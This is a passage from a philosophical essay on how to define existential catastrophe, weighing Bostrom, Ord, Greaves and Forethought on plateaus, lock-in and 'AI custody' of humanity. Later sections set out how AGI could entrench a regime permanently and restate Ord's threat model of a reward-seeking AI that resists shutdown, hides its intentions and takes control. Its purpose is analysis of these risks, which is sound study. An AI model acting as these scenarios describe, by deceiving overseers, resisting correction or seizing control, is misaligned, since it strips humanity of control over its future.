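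Ord's model supports part of this objection. A 1% enhancement and a 1% proportional increase in humanity's chance of survival both multiply the expected value of the future by 1.01, so survival has no special status in the model. Ord still thinks reducing existential risk has an advantage in practice. Most improvements would probably have happened later anyway, and so are not true enhancements, whereas an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

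*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, develops the objection with a case called Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice because it lowers existential risk and a 5% loss is too small to be a catastrophe. But humanity can expect 99% of the future's full value without the government, compared with only 95% with it.

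The paper separates an action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, from its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Here the existential impact is a gain of one percentage point and the trajectory impact is a loss of five. Under maxipok, only the existential impact counts. In the worked example above, the net loss of four points would be 40 billion units, forty times the value of a permanent plateau at the present level.

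### How good are the futures in which humanity survives?

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that surviving civilizations probably won't do about as well as possible. If nearly all of them did, trajectory impact would hardly matter. He divides the task of improving the future into Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be if it does, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

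In his example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives would raise that future's value from 10% to 100%, with an 80% chance of survival. That is a gain of 72%, 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If Surviving were 95% and Flourishing 5%, guaranteeing the best future would do 361 times as much good as guaranteeing survival.

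These figures compare the sizes of two problems and don't measure how much progress anyone could make on either. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that it is unclear how to improve Flourishing. He claims only that the two tasks have broadly similar priority.

The low figure for Flourishing needs its own argument. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "eutopia" as a future at least 90% as good as that. They think only a narrow range of futures would qualify as eutopia, partly because the value of a future may be the product of many factors. A civilization that scored 60% on each of five such factors, for example, would achieve only about 8% of the possible value. It might have abolished war and poverty but still treat billions of digital minds badly, or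 use most of its resources on things of little worth.

An outcome that few possible futures contain can still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Future people might likewise work out what is valuable and aim for it. MacAskill doubts that they will, but he is predicting the motives of people whose abilities and institutions we can barely imagine, so the 10% figure is best read as his judgement.

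A low percentage can also mislead readers about what life would be like. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might score no higher. Likewise, the future scored at 0.1% in the worked example contains a billion years of lives as good as today's.

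If most advanced civilizations fall far short of the best future, as MacAskill argues, then humanity loses less by stopping than a comparison with that future suggests. Suppose the trillion units in the worked example are the best feasible outcome and the average surviving civilization achieves a tenth of them. A permanent plateau at the present level is then worth 1% of what humanity could have expected, instead of 0.1%. Stopping there would still be an enormous loss, but a higher plateau, at 50 units a year, would be half as good as the average alternative.

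### Are two bins nearly enough?

Bostrom has replied to Beckstead that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which quotes the reply, uses the name Dichotomy for the claim that they do. If Dichotomy is true, the future's value will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high level, and no one can produce an outcome in between. Maxipok would then be nearly right, because the only way to make a large difference would be to move humanity from the bad category to the good one.

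Bostrom expects two bins because many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best path. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would keep correcting its mistakes until it achieved something like 90%. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep them from changing his mind. Even people with more resources than they could use on themselves might spend the surplus on endless temples to a favourite god.

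Stagnation fits Bostrom's picture better than these cases do. A civilization can correct its mistakes only while it can still change, so a permanent ban on development would keep it in the lower bin while civilizations still free to develop moved up.

Another defence of two bins is that value may have an upper limit. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people, with no more war or environmental destruction. Intuitively, no future could be so much better that we should give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. The model in the worked example conflicts with that intuition, at least about the plateau, because a 0.1% chance of a trillion units is worth a billion, the same as a guaranteed plateau.

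If value had an upper limit, outcomes would again divide into successes and catastrophes, but a plateau might count as a success instead of a catastrophe. If a few billion happy people on Earth already came close to the limit, a comfortable plateau would be nearly as good as any other outcome, yet people following Bostrom's rule would try to avoid it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the upper limit on value for two main reasons. First, the limit would make the value of helping people today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens had fared, which seems absurd. Second, suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. If only the good has a limit, and that limit is low, even a tiny chance of a vast hell could make humanity's survival bad on average. Neither objection is decisive against someone who favors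 a limit mainly because gambling with extinction seems mad.

The last defence is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life. If a civilization could produce experiences like that continuously, any civilization that didn't would be close to worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on this. If it is true, technological maturity matters much less than Bostrom's classification suggests, because a civilization that filled the galaxy with merely pleasant lives would be in the lower bin with one that never left Earth.

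Even then, different groups might divide the universe. If the people who pursued the best goods controlled 30% of it, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum, and a small change in their share would be a trajectory change that maxipok does not account for.

Some people instead defend maxipok on the ground that only catastrophes have permanent effects. But a sceptic who thinks that even world dictatorships eventually fade should also doubt that stagnation would be permanent, and should worry only about the end of civilization. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that lasting effects are quite likely, and that they could come from space settlement as well as from the familiar case of AI enforcers whose values never change. Groups that settled different stars might be able to hold them for ever, because the distances between them favour the defender.

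Sorting outcomes into two bins therefore works tolerably well for low plateaus, if value keeps rising with resources. For example, a treaty might remove a 1% risk of extinction but create a 2% risk of a permanent plateau at the present level. Both outcomes count as catastrophes under maxipok, so the treaty should be rejected, and a full calculation with the figures in the worked example gives the same result. If the treaty instead created no risk of a plateau but made every later century 5% worse, it would be acceptable under maxipok but not under the full calculation.

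## How large and how lasting must the loss be?

A rule that treats existential catastrophes as special, such as maxipok, needs a line between them and lesser losses. Bostrom uses the word "drastically" without specifying where that line is, and Ord leaves his threshold vague. Greaves comes closest to drawing one. She works through definitions based on extinction, value actually lost, expected value and potential, and arrives at a formula that people can apply to particular cases. Applying it to a plateau or to AI custody requires an estimate of how likely humanity is ever to recover, which depends on whether any social order can last for a billion years.

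### Measuring a loss against extinction

Greaves rejects definitions that cover only extinction, but she still uses extinction as the standard for how bad an event must be. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse.

Using extinction as the standard for comparison works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. Someone who believes that humans do more harm to animals than good to themselves would find that many harmless events are "as bad as extinction". Greaves suggests that such a person could measure disasters against the value of human lives, ignoring the effects on animals.

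The most direct definition looks at what actually happens, and counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves takes that value to be the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because she is comparing two futures, she doesn't need to decide which future has exactly zero value. The comparison also excludes anything that would exist with or without us, such as the pleasures of distant aliens.

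On this definition, nobody can be sure that an existential catastrophe has happened until the future is over. If an AI took humans into custody and a revolt freed them after ten thousand years with their prospects intact, no existential catastrophe would have occurred, however hopeless their situation had looked.

The definition also counts some odd events as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, and the small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, one of those children founds a permanent world tyranny. By this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this slightly strange but harmless, since not helping might just as easily have led to tyranny. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths were part of the Boxing Day tsunami, would exclude this case along with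 the tyrant's takeover, because nearly all of the takeover's harm comes long afterward.

### Expected value and the fraction α

The alternative is to judge an event by its effect on the future's *expected* value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this in *Existential risk and existential hope* (2015), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves adds the words "of the future of humanity", because if the universe is full of happy aliens whom we will never meet, even human extinction would remove only a small fraction of the total value.

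In words, an event C is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than a fraction α of what immediate, painless extinction would take away. In symbols:

E − E_C > α × (E − E_X)

Here E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C is its expected value if C occurs, and E_X is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept is vague in the same way.

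To apply this to AI custody, let the best future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 0.5 before the AI takes over. Under custody, humanity has a probability p of one day recovering completely, which would be worth 1. Assume for simplicity that custody without recovery is worth nothing compared with the best future. The expected value under custody is then p, so the loss is 0.5 − p.

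At α = 90%, custody is an existential catastrophe if the loss exceeds 0.45, which means that p, the chance of full recovery, is below 5%. At α = 50%, the loss must exceed 0.25, so p must be below 25%. Greaves suggests both thresholds, and custody with a 10% chance of full recovery meets only the 50% one.

The answer also depends on how good humanity's prospects were beforehand.

| Expected value before custody | Counts at α = 90% if p is below | Counts at α = 50% if p is below |
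|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 1% |

In the bottom row, humanity was already very probably doomed. If custody offered a 5% chance of full recovery, it would raise the expected value of the future from 0.02 to 0.05. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", which Greaves defines as one that adds at least roughly as much expected value as humanity's future already had. Whether custody is a catastrophe or a rescue could therefore depend on how promising humanity's future was beforehand.

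If custody without recovery is worth 0.01 rather than nothing, the 5% threshold drops only to about 4%. But if it is worth 0.05 or more, custody can't be an existential catastrophe at α = 90%, whatever the chance of recovery, and at 0.25 or more it can't be one at α = 50% either. So if a billion contented people on Earth would achieve a quarter of all possible value, as some might think, their custody isn't an existential catastrophe at either level.

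It is also uncertain whether human extinction would be a total and permanent loss. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, gives better than even odds that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would eventually rebuild civilization. It also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. If these replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it appears.

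In the worked example, extinction would then leave 0.375 instead of nothing, and humanity's own contribution would shrink to 0.125. Custody could lose far more than 0.125, because an AI that holds the reachable universe forever also keeps out whoever might have replaced us. On these figures, custody passes the 90% threshold even with a 38% chance of full recovery. The odds are guesses, but under the formula custody can be worse than extinction even if everyone in custody has a good life.

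### Gradual and expected catastrophes

The formula applies to single events, but custody might be imposed in stages. An AI could ban AI research in one century, space travel in the next and human enhancement in the one after that. If each ban removed 40% of the remaining expected value, the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, then 0.18, then about 0.11. No single ban passes even the 50% threshold, but together they remove 78% of the value. It is sensible to treat the whole series as one event, but the formula doesn't specify how to divide history into events.

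A terrible outcome that everyone expects causes a similar difficulty. Greaves points out that if it is already almost certain, its arrival hardly changes the expected value and so isn't an existential catastrophe. For example, suppose a free future is worth 1 and custody 0.01. If people are already 99% sure that custody is coming, the expected value of the future is just under 0.02. When custody arrives, that value falls by slightly less than half, which isn't an existential catastrophe even at α = 50%.

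Greaves discusses a related puzzle about the past. If a permanent tyranny took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, then the probabilities in 2023 already reflect the takeover, so it no longer changes them. She answers that we can judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened or became inevitable. That answer also works for custody that people foresaw.

### The secret lock-in

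Greaves tests her formula on a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Does the existential catastrophe happen when the dictators take over, or when everyone else finds out that the regime is permanent?

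Most of us would say the catastrophe happens at the takeover. The discovery is dreadful news, but it doesn't strengthen the regime. The formula can give a different answer, though, depending on how we calculate E_C.

Suppose people give the resistance a 40% chance of restoring the best future, so the expected value is 0.4. When they learn about the lock-in, the expected value falls to zero. If E_C is defined by conditioning, as the value they would expect after learning that C had occurred, then the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe.

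Greaves prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging, which considers only what the event would cause. If a barometer's needle drops by itself, a storm is probably coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause a lock-in. Imaging leaves the chance of recovery at 40% and the expected value at 0.4, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe. Greaves admits that this makes little practical difference, since nobody would waste resources trying to prevent the discovery.

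However, her verdict on the takeover requires a full description of the event. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", people who give the resistance a 40% chance should expect a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, which is too small for either threshold. If it is "a dictatorship takes over and AI makes it permanent", the whole 0.5 is lost. People who disagree about whether an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe may be applying the formula to different events.

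Another solution is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. President Kennedy seems to have meant a chance of this kind when he put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis "between one out of three and even". In the secret lock-in, the objective chance of recovery collapses when the dictators take over, and the discovery doesn't lower it further.

Greaves thinks this is defensible but complicated, because the chance of an event can depend on the level at which we describe the world. A political scientist looking at AI custody might see a strong resistance movement with a decent chance of success, while an engineer might see a machine that the movement cannot damage.

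### Potential with an escape hatch

Most writers define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, not of expected value. On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects that almost nothing becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity.

She also describes a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", which will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so if potential means the value of that future, humanity has lost none. But in the worked example, the expected value would fall from 0.5 to 0.01, a loss of 98%.

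Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects this because in many of the feared catastrophes, people don't follow the best course. For example, assuming that a world dictator will behave impeccably removes the reason to fear the dictatorship. She concludes that the only workable reading equates potential with expected value, and that it is less confusing to just say "expected value".

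This makes the Decliners, who could resume research at any time but keep voting against it, harder to exclude from the category. Their best future is still open, but if they will almost certainly never pursue it, its expected value is small. Greaves notes that never settling space isn't naturally an event, so it wouldn't naturally count as a catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely could count as one. A single vote that permanently turned the Decliners against research might therefore qualify, even if their constitution allowed them to reverse it at any time.

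### Permanence as an added condition

The formula doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves uses a case she admits is unrealistic to show why someone might want to add that condition. A powerful sadist creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, yet people in 2201 have as good a future ahead of them as they would have had without the sadist.

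Her preferred definition excludes the case because it requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. In a note she offers a strict sense of "permanent", in which, at every later time, a large fraction of the value still to come must be missing. A thousand-year ban on research would not meet this condition if people afterward had the same future they would have had without it.

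Greaves presents permanence as a descriptive condition that focuses an evaluative definition on realistic cases. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a definition with no evaluative words might have advantages, for instance among scientists who avoid open value judgements. She doubts this, and the only purely descriptive definition she finds is extinction, which is too narrow.

Requiring permanence also makes a lucky escape awkward to describe. If the resistance succeeds despite having only a 1% chance, Greaves would say that an existential catastrophe happened and an existential eucatastrophe followed. Ord defines existential catastrophes as irreversible, so on his view the successful revolt would seem to show that no existential catastrophe had happened.

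### How likely is a plateau to last a billion years?

Bostrom argued in his 2009 essay that the longer the period we consider, the less likely a civilization is to stay within a narrow band of development. It may reach a posthuman condition or go extinct. A plateau continues only as long as neither happens, and extinction would end it permanently.

This is a demanding condition. If the chance of a breakout is h every year, the chance that a plateau lasts N years is (1 − h)^N. For a plateau to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, h must be about 7 in 10 billion, or roughly one in 14 million per century.

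| Yearly chance of a breakout | Time the plateau has an even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 years | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | about 690,000 years | practically zero |
| 7 in 10 billion | a billion years | 50% |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 7 billion years | 90% |

A government with a one-in-a-million chance of falling each year would be extremely secure by historical standards, but it would almost certainly fall long before the Earth became uninhabitable.

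The calculation assumes that the risk never changes. Bostrom allowed for change when he wrote that a cycle of collapse and recovery will eventually end unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero quickly enough. He treated plateaus as similar but somewhat more stable, because a plateau can settle into complete stasis.

The argument about permanence depends mostly on how quickly a regime can reduce its own risk of falling. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first century and that risk halves every century, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. If the risk is instead 5% in the second century, 3.3% in the third, 2.5% in the fourth and so on, the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it still has about a 19% chance of lasting a billion years.

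How a plateau ends also matters, since p in the worked example is the chance of full recovery. If every plateau ends but four in five end in extinction, p is at most 20%. A plateau would then count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, even though it was certain to end.

### How AI could make a regime last

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter Greaves cites, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes were especially vulnerable when a leader died and when their subjects could compare themselves with freer countries. If rulers lived longer, successions would be less frequent, and a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. This suggests that a regime might last for centuries, but a billion years is a much stronger claim.

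For some time the stronger claim had little support. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this century may be the most important one. He called his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave a much fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less everything the human mind can. They call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain and some development has greatly reduced that uncertainty. The feature needn't stay constant, so an endless cycle of boom and bust can be locked in as well as a plateau.

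Forethought summarizes their argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It gives the AGI control of the army and police, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the AIs in daily use learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they are still faithful to the constitution, rather as if Americans could still ask James Madison what he meant whenever they disagreed about it.

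Copying protects a regime very well against accidents. If each copy has a 1% chance of destruction in any century, and the regime keeps ten copies in separate places and replaces any it loses, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in a hundred billion billion. A billion-year regime can tolerate a chance as high as one in 14 million per century.

Forethought adds ways in which rulers and their subjects could stop changing. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also choose the preferences of AI systems and perhaps of human children. Subjects designed to love the regime would never rebel, so no one would need to watch them. People might also make their own beliefs permanent, as a zealot might choose to become incapable of doubting his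 religion.

How long such a regime lasts also depends on what could disturb it from outside. Better technology would help rulers foresee natural disasters and avoid their own mistakes. A technologically mature civilization would have no revolutionary inventions left to upset it. Even without a world government, rival states would be no threat if defence became so much easier than attack that no state could conquer another. Countries might even sign treaties that AGIs enforced indefinitely, provided each side could inspect the other's AIs and confirm their loyalty to the treaty.

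These developments could reinforce one another. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. For example, a world government that was secure for ten years might use that time to build a surveillance system that kept it secure for a hundred, then use the hundred years to develop loyal AGI. Its risk of falling would drop steeply from one period to the next, which is what a lasting plateau requires under Bostrom's argument.

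### Weak points in the case for permanence

All of this reasoning is about technologies that nobody has yet used in this way. No human institution has lasted even ten thousand years, so the claim goes at least a hundred thousand times beyond any record we have. MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. In Forethought's essay, he estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

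People living under the regime would need a very long time to learn whether it was permanent. A regime with a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of falling has a 90% chance of surviving its first thousand years. After a thousand years of calm, its subjects could still not know whether it would last for ten thousand years or a billion.

Copies of an AGI protect a regime only against failures that affect them separately. If the original AGI misunderstood a clause of the constitution, every copy misunderstands it too, and checking the copies against the original won't reveal the mistake. The original's knowledge of the world would also become outdated. A constitution written for humans on Earth might not cover a new kind of digital mind. An AGI that can't reinterpret it for new cases may fail, but repeated reinterpretation might gradually change its meaning. An immortal human ruler may also lose interest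 in tyranny over a million years, unless he has altered himself to prevent that.

An ordinary human plateau would be hard to make permanent because the best methods of preserving a regime require extremely advanced technology. The rulers would need enough technology to secure their power but would have to stop developing it before it transformed the world, and the inventions they left unmade could eventually end their rule. Bostrom similarly suspects that whatever enforced a permanent halt would itself create a posthuman condition.

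AI custody largely escapes this difficulty. The AI can keep humans stagnant without stagnating itself, because it can develop whatever technology it needs and deny it to them. It only has to preserve its own goals, not make humans loyal or make an AGI loyal to humans. A permanent plateau is therefore much more plausible under an AI than under a human government, though the AI could still change its mind, or its copies around distant stars could diverge and come into conflict. The case as described rules out both possibilities, but either might happen with a real AI.

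Someone who is unsure whether an AI custodian would last can still assign a probability to it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the AI could keep its goals forever, and an 80% chance that it would soon fail and humanity would recover fully. By the expected-value formula, its takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, because the chance of full recovery is 80%. By the definition based on value actually lost, there is a 20% chance that it is one, and most people would think that risk well worth preventing.

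### Release is not the same as recovery

The calculations so far have used the chance of full recovery. An AI could free the humans without giving them back what they lost.

Suppose the AI releases everyone after a hundred million years and lets them research whatever they like. By then it has settled the galaxies within tens of millions of light years, and its spacecraft are heading for the others, too far ahead to be overtaken. If distance also favours the defender, nobody could take those galaxies from it. The freed humans would have hundreds of millions of years left on Earth but could not settle anywhere else.

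If humans released from custody can achieve only 1% of what the best future would have contained, their release adds about 0.01 to the expected value of the future. That is below both thresholds in the worked example, 0.05 and 0.25. Custody would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone knew from the start that it would end.

More generally, if custody itself is worth very little, the expected value under custody is the chance of release multiplied by the share of the best future that people could still achieve afterward. The table shows how large that share must be for custody *not* to count as an existential catastrophe, if the future was worth 0.5 before custody.

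| Chance of release | Share needed at α = 90% | Share needed at α = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | impossible |

Most of the factors that reduce the share get worse with time. An AI that let people go after a century might have taken only the nearest stars, and some of the people it released might remember how to do research. After a hundred million years, nobody would have any experience of running an advanced civilization, and if the AI had bred them to be content, they might not want one. If it released them just before the Earth became uninhabitable, they would have very little time to use their freedom.

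The reason for the release also matters. An AI that chooses to release people may keep everything beyond the Earth, but one that breaks down might leave behind working spacecraft, factories around thousands of stars and a complete record of its science. People who learned to use these could recover faster than their ancestors could have built them from scratch, unless the AI had already used up the energy.

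## Which category fits human survival under AI custody?

AI custody has no single place in the classifications described so far, mainly because they either differ on whether a ruling AI is part of humanity or leave that question open. If it isn't, the case is a crunch in Bostrom's 2002 scheme and a plateau in his 2013 scheme. If it is, the case could be a shriek, a flawed realization or no existential catastrophe at all. Other writers ask instead who controls the future, and humans in custody have clearly lost that control.

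### A crunch for the humans, a shriek for the world

If we consider only the billion people on Earth, custody is clearly a crunch. Human life continues, but nobody will ever become posthuman, because the AI forbids it. If an ordinary human government imposed the same rules, this would almost settle which category fits.

But the ruler is a superintelligence, and in 2002 Bostrom seems to have classified a world by its most advanced inhabitants. The best evidence is his scenario of takeover by a "transcending upload". An upload is a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer that carries out the same computations. Such a mind would be fairly easy to enhance, and each improvement would make it better at improving itself. If this happened quickly, one upload might become superhumanly intelligent while everybody else stayed at roughly the human level. It could then prevent anyone else from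 uploading if it wanted to, and the world might reflect the wishes of a single egoist.

Everyone but the upload is in a position much like custody, because a being they cannot resist keeps them human. Yet Bostrom calls the scenario a shriek, evidently because one posthuman is enough for "some form of posthumanity" to exist, even if billions of people are shut out of it. He applies the same rule in his footnote about a superintelligence that holds humanity back, which he counts as a crunch only if the machine is too limited to be posthuman itself.

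To count as a shriek, an outcome must also realize only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. An AI that covered the galaxies with copies of one pattern would meet that condition, but one that created an enormous variety of flourishing beings might not. In that case, human survival under its custody wouldn't be a shriek, and if the AI's own posthumanity is enough to rule out a crunch, the 2002 scheme would have no category for it.

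Bostrom's 2009 essay complicates the classification because a society can meet its definition of posthuman just because psychological suffering has become rare. A sufficiently attentive AI might bring that about for the people it looks after. They would then have left the plateau, even if the AI never let them invent anything.

### Does "humanity" include the AI?

In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, the classification depends on whether "humanity", meaning Earth-originating intelligent life, includes the AI.

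If it doesn't, custody is plateauing. The AI's own technology doesn't change this, because even if the AI builds people excellent hospitals, it still prevents them from developing the technologies they lack.

If the AI does belong to humanity, humanity has reached technological maturity, and the classification depends on how the AI uses its power. If it turns the galaxies into machines that calculate the digits of pi, with nobody there to care about the answer, the outcome is a flawed realization, because mature technology has produced only a tiny part of the value it could have. If the AI instead fills the galaxies with excellent lives, humanity in Bostrom's sense has done very well.

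| | The AI wastes the galaxies | The AI fills the galaxies with excellent lives |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is not part of humanity | Plateauing | Plateauing |
| The AI is part of humanity | Flawed realization | No existential catastrophe |

If the AI wastes the galaxies, the outcome is a catastrophe however humanity is defined, and the definition affects only what the catastrophe is called. The definition matters more if the AI uses the galaxies well, because it then determines whether the outcome is a catastrophe at all.

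A billion people could be forbidden to develop for a billion years, beside a brilliant civilization that will never let them join it, without this being an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 distinction between global and local disasters helps explain this very odd result, because a global disaster must affect all of humankind "and our successors". If the AI's minds are our successors, custody harms only some of Earth's intelligent life and is a local disaster, like the permanent enslavement of one people. The complaint that Bostrom treats the destruction of a people as merely local would then extend to his treatment of everyone now alive.

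The oddity would arise even if no machine were called human. Imagine that ten thousand people seize the reachable universe and forbid everyone else's descendants to develop or to leave Earth. The conquerors' own descendants flourish around billions of stars. They are undoubtedly human, so humanity seems to have reached maturity and may have achieved most of what it could. It also seems to have wronged a billion people in every generation. Bostrom's classes describe how a total turned out, and a billion people can make up very little of a total that includes the galaxies.

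Excluding the AI from humanity also has an odd consequence, because nothing that happens beyond the Earth can then affect whether the outcome counts as permanent stagnation. It would count even if the galaxies contained the best lives ever lived, many of them led by beings who love Mozart and regard themselves as our heirs.

It is also unclear why an AI's place of origin should matter. Suppose a machine built near another star reached the Earth and imposed the same rules. Humans would live exactly as they would under an AI built on Earth, but the case would count as plateauing, even if the machine's civilization were magnificent, because the machine wouldn't be Earth-originating.

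Greaves's measure of humanity's future partly explains the difference, because it leaves out anything that would exist without us. The alien machine's civilization would probably have existed anyway, so it doesn't make up for what custody takes away, whereas a civilization founded by our own AI would not have existed without us. A civilization's origin matters here because we can use it to judge whether our history brought that civilization about.

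### When another kind of being takes over

Greaves's view that another kind of being could replace humans without any loss from an impartial standpoint gives a reason to accept the odd result. For her, the replacement needs a high capacity for well-being and enough intelligence to develop technology that supports large populations and might one day allow space settlement. Her examples include genetically enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligence, and a competitor species changed by mutation.

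This argument applies even if the human species disappears. Under AI custody the species survives, so someone who accepts the argument has one less reason to regret that outcome.

Greaves and Bostrom differ over the requirement about well-being. A machine that felt nothing might still meet Bostrom's 2013 definition of intelligent life. Greaves's best definition of an extinction catastrophe refers to "intelligent, sentient life", which would exclude that machine. If the machine created many beings with good lives, the value would come from those lives, and the machine would matter only because it created them.

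Greaves's point is also limited to the impartial view, and she doesn't argue against having a special concern for human beings. Someone with that concern may think that humanity has lost nearly everything, while admitting that the universe has not. Similarly, a father whose son loses a job to a better candidate can agree that the firm made the right choice and still be sorry for his son.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay by Vladimir Nesov, draws the boundary differently. He describes the future of humanity as all later developments and minds that originate from modern human civilization. He accepts that this future may eventually contain few or no biological humans, but he excludes sufficiently alien AIs from it unless the minds that do belong to it endorse them, on reflection, as a good part of it.

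By Nesov's test, an AI that people only tolerate is still an outsider, however happy it is. People might instead come to see its civilization as their own and take pride in it, as grandparents might take pride in grandchildren who have emigrated.

Custody makes such an endorsement hard to trust, because the AI decides what people may learn. It could teach a hundred generations flattering accounts of its work. It also forbids enhancement, so people would have to judge a vast and strange civilization with present-day brains. Their approval would count for more if they could withhold it without consequences and had independent evidence about what the AI was doing.

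### Is comfortable custody a dystopia?

*The precipice* describes an unrecoverable dystopia as having a "terrible form, with little or no value". Ord discusses AI separately, in a passage that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He begins by observing that humans control their fate in a way that chimpanzees and blackbirds do not, and that they owe this control to their mental abilities. Humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth if an AI surpassed them in almost every domain, and they might then lose that control.

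Ord explains the danger using reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding some actions and punishing others. A very capable system trained to obtain as much reward as possible would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing what it was rewarded for. Taking control of the future would help it do all of this. Since people would resist, it would also have reason to hide its intentions until they could no longer resist effectively.

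Ord presents this as an existential risk, but his argument doesn't require the AI to kill everyone, because humanity loses control of its future whether or not anybody dies. He mentions violence only as one possible means, suggesting that people under the AI's control might cripple the rest of humanity with weapons of mass destruction.

Ord thinks a takeover might follow even a sincere attempt to build a good AI. Human values are too complex to write down, and he expects any near-term attempt to give them to a machine to produce only a flawed copy. The result could be "the shallowness of a *Brave New World*, or the disempowerment of *With Folded Hands*". *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, is probably the closest thing in fiction to AI custody. In it, robots built to protect people from harm take over all their work and forbid anything that might hurt them. Ord calls both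 outcomes "sort of best-case scenarios", because they assume the builders at least tried to get human values right.

He also gives them as examples of attempts at utopia going terribly wrong, which suggests that a comfortable world can have a "terrible form". But he doesn't say why these worlds are terrible, and there are at least three possible reasons. People might lead shallow lives, they might have lost control, or they might have missed a much better future.

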